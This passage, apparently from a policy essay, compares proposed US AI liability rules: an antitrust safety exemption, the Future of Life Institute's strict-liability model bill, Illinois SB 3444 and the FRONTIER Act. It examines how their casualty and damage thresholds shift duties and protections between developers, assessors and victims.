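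Leaving out a number makes sense for this purpose because two companies that notice a dangerous capability need to know immediately whether they may discuss it. With a 50-person threshold, they would risk antitrust liability if a court later decided that the danger had threatened only 40 people. Their lawyers would probably tell them to keep quiet in doubtful cases, when a second opinion is most useful.

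A vague definition could let companies use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or hold back a competitor. To guard against this, Latta would require them to notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing before agreeing to a delay. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and exclusively for security. The exemption for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing or boycotts, and either agency could ask a court to stop an arrangement it considered unreasonable.

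### Strict liability for catastrophic harm

The Future of Life Institute proposed a model bill in July 2026 that would apply only after a disaster. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the company that built a model has the evidence about its design and training. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would have to show that the model caused their losses, but not that the developer was careless or the model defective.

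Harm counts as catastrophic under the model bill if it reaches any one of these levels, in a single event or over any 12 months:

- 100 deaths;
- 500 serious injuries;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- $1 billion in property damage.

Because deaths and injuries have separate thresholds, an attack with 90 deaths and 400 serious injuries would meet neither, although it would far exceed California's combined figure of 50. The Tokyo sarin attack, which killed 14 people and severely injured about 50, would probably also fall short of both, unless it disrupted the subway enough to qualify under the infrastructure provision. An outage like CrowdStrike's could qualify under that provision without any deaths.

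The 12-month period covers harms that SB 53's single-incident wording excludes. For example, a court could add up the losses from 41 unrelated frauds of $25 million each. A hundred suicides over a year could also count if the families could prove that the same model caused them. That would still be very difficult, because strict liability removes the need to prove fault but not causation.

In 2024, the institute asked Wiener to drop SB 1047's $500 million figure, partly because developers couldn't assess it in preliminary tests. The institute's own bill uses a figure twice as large, but this is consistent with its objection because the bill is a liability law. A court deciding a claim after a disaster can count the dead and value the damage, while a developer testing an unfinished model can only guess.

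The threshold fits less well with the institute's main analogy, which compares frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives. American law has long imposed strict liability for those activities, so a company that blasts rock is liable even for a neighbour's single broken window. Under the model bill, the families of 99 people killed by an AI-assisted attack would have to prove fault, but if 100 people died, none of the families would. At $10 million in damages per death, one more death could turn a doubtful claim for $990 million into a much stronger one for $1 billion.

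A gradual scale would avoid this jump, but the sharp threshold limits a severe rule to disasters that ordinary lawsuits and insurance handle badly. It also leaves small developers and everyday chatbot errors under existing law. The bill preserves other claims, so victims of harm below the threshold would keep the rights they have now.

Other provisions would stop developers from passing the cost to someone else. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own, and contracts that make customers cover the developer's losses would be void. A company that released its model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from altered versions. This would most affect developers of open models, who can't recall copies or monitor their use.

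### Illinois SB 3444, a shield that begins at 100 people

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it didn't cause them intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before releasing the model. The bill would therefore protect a merely negligent developer that met the other conditions. It doesn't appear to have become law. In May 2026, the legislature passed SB 315, which requires yearly audits.

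Cunningham's bill defines "critical harm" almost exactly as New York's original RAISE Act did. Both set the thresholds at 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and both cover harm caused by weapons or by crime-like conduct of a model acting alone. New York's sponsors used the definition to forbid dangerous releases, while Cunningham's bill makes such harm the condition for protecting the developer.

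The conditions for that protection are easy to meet, because the developer writes its own protocol and the bill sets no minimum safety standard for it. The developer has to follow the protocol only "prior to the release", so one that later ignored warnings about misuse might keep its protection unless a court found it reckless. A developer that already had a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

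The threshold can leave victims of a deadlier attack with a weaker claim. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that gives expert help with a chemical attack. If the attack kills 60 people, the bill doesn't apply and the families can sue for negligence, but if it kills 120, they must prove that the developer was reckless.

The FRONTIER Act contains a smaller shield of this kind for organisations that assess models. A licensed assessor couldn't be sued over losses from a catastrophic risk that materialises in a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a model stole $2 billion without killing or seriously injuring anyone, the bill would bar claims against the assessor even for deliberate wrongdoing. Some protection may be necessary, because few firms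 would assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. The government could revoke a careless assessor's licence, but that wouldn't compensate the victims.

The table compares hypothetical attacks in which a frontier model gave expert help with a weapon. The attacks differ in the number of people killed, and none causes other serious injuries or much property damage.

| Rule | 40 deaths | 60 deaths | 120 deaths | Who gains if the threshold falls |
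| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53's duty to assess such a risk | No duty | Duty | Duty | People at risk |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability | Victims must prove fault | Victims must prove fault | No need to prove fault | Victims |
| SB 3444's shield for developers | No shield | No shield | Shield, if the developer meets the conditions | Developers |
| FRONTIER Act's immunity for assessors | Probably none | Immunity | Immunity | Assessors |

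A high threshold narrows any duty or protection from liability that depends on it. California required developers to consider more dangers when it lowered its threshold from 100 people to 50. The same change to SB 3444 would have taken negligence claims away from more victims.

Which side wants a higher casualty count would also depend on whether reaching the threshold protects the developer or burdens it. Under SB 3444, a developer facing 95 undisputed casualties would want a court to treat five broken wrists as serious injuries, while the victims' lawyers would call them minor. Under a law that imposed duties or strict liability at the same figure, the two sides would swap positions. The FRONTIER Act could produce both arguments after a single attack. If the attack killed far fewer people than the developer had foreseen, the developer might deny that a catastrophic risk had materialised,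 to avoid reporting it, while the assessor might insist that one had, to gain immunity.
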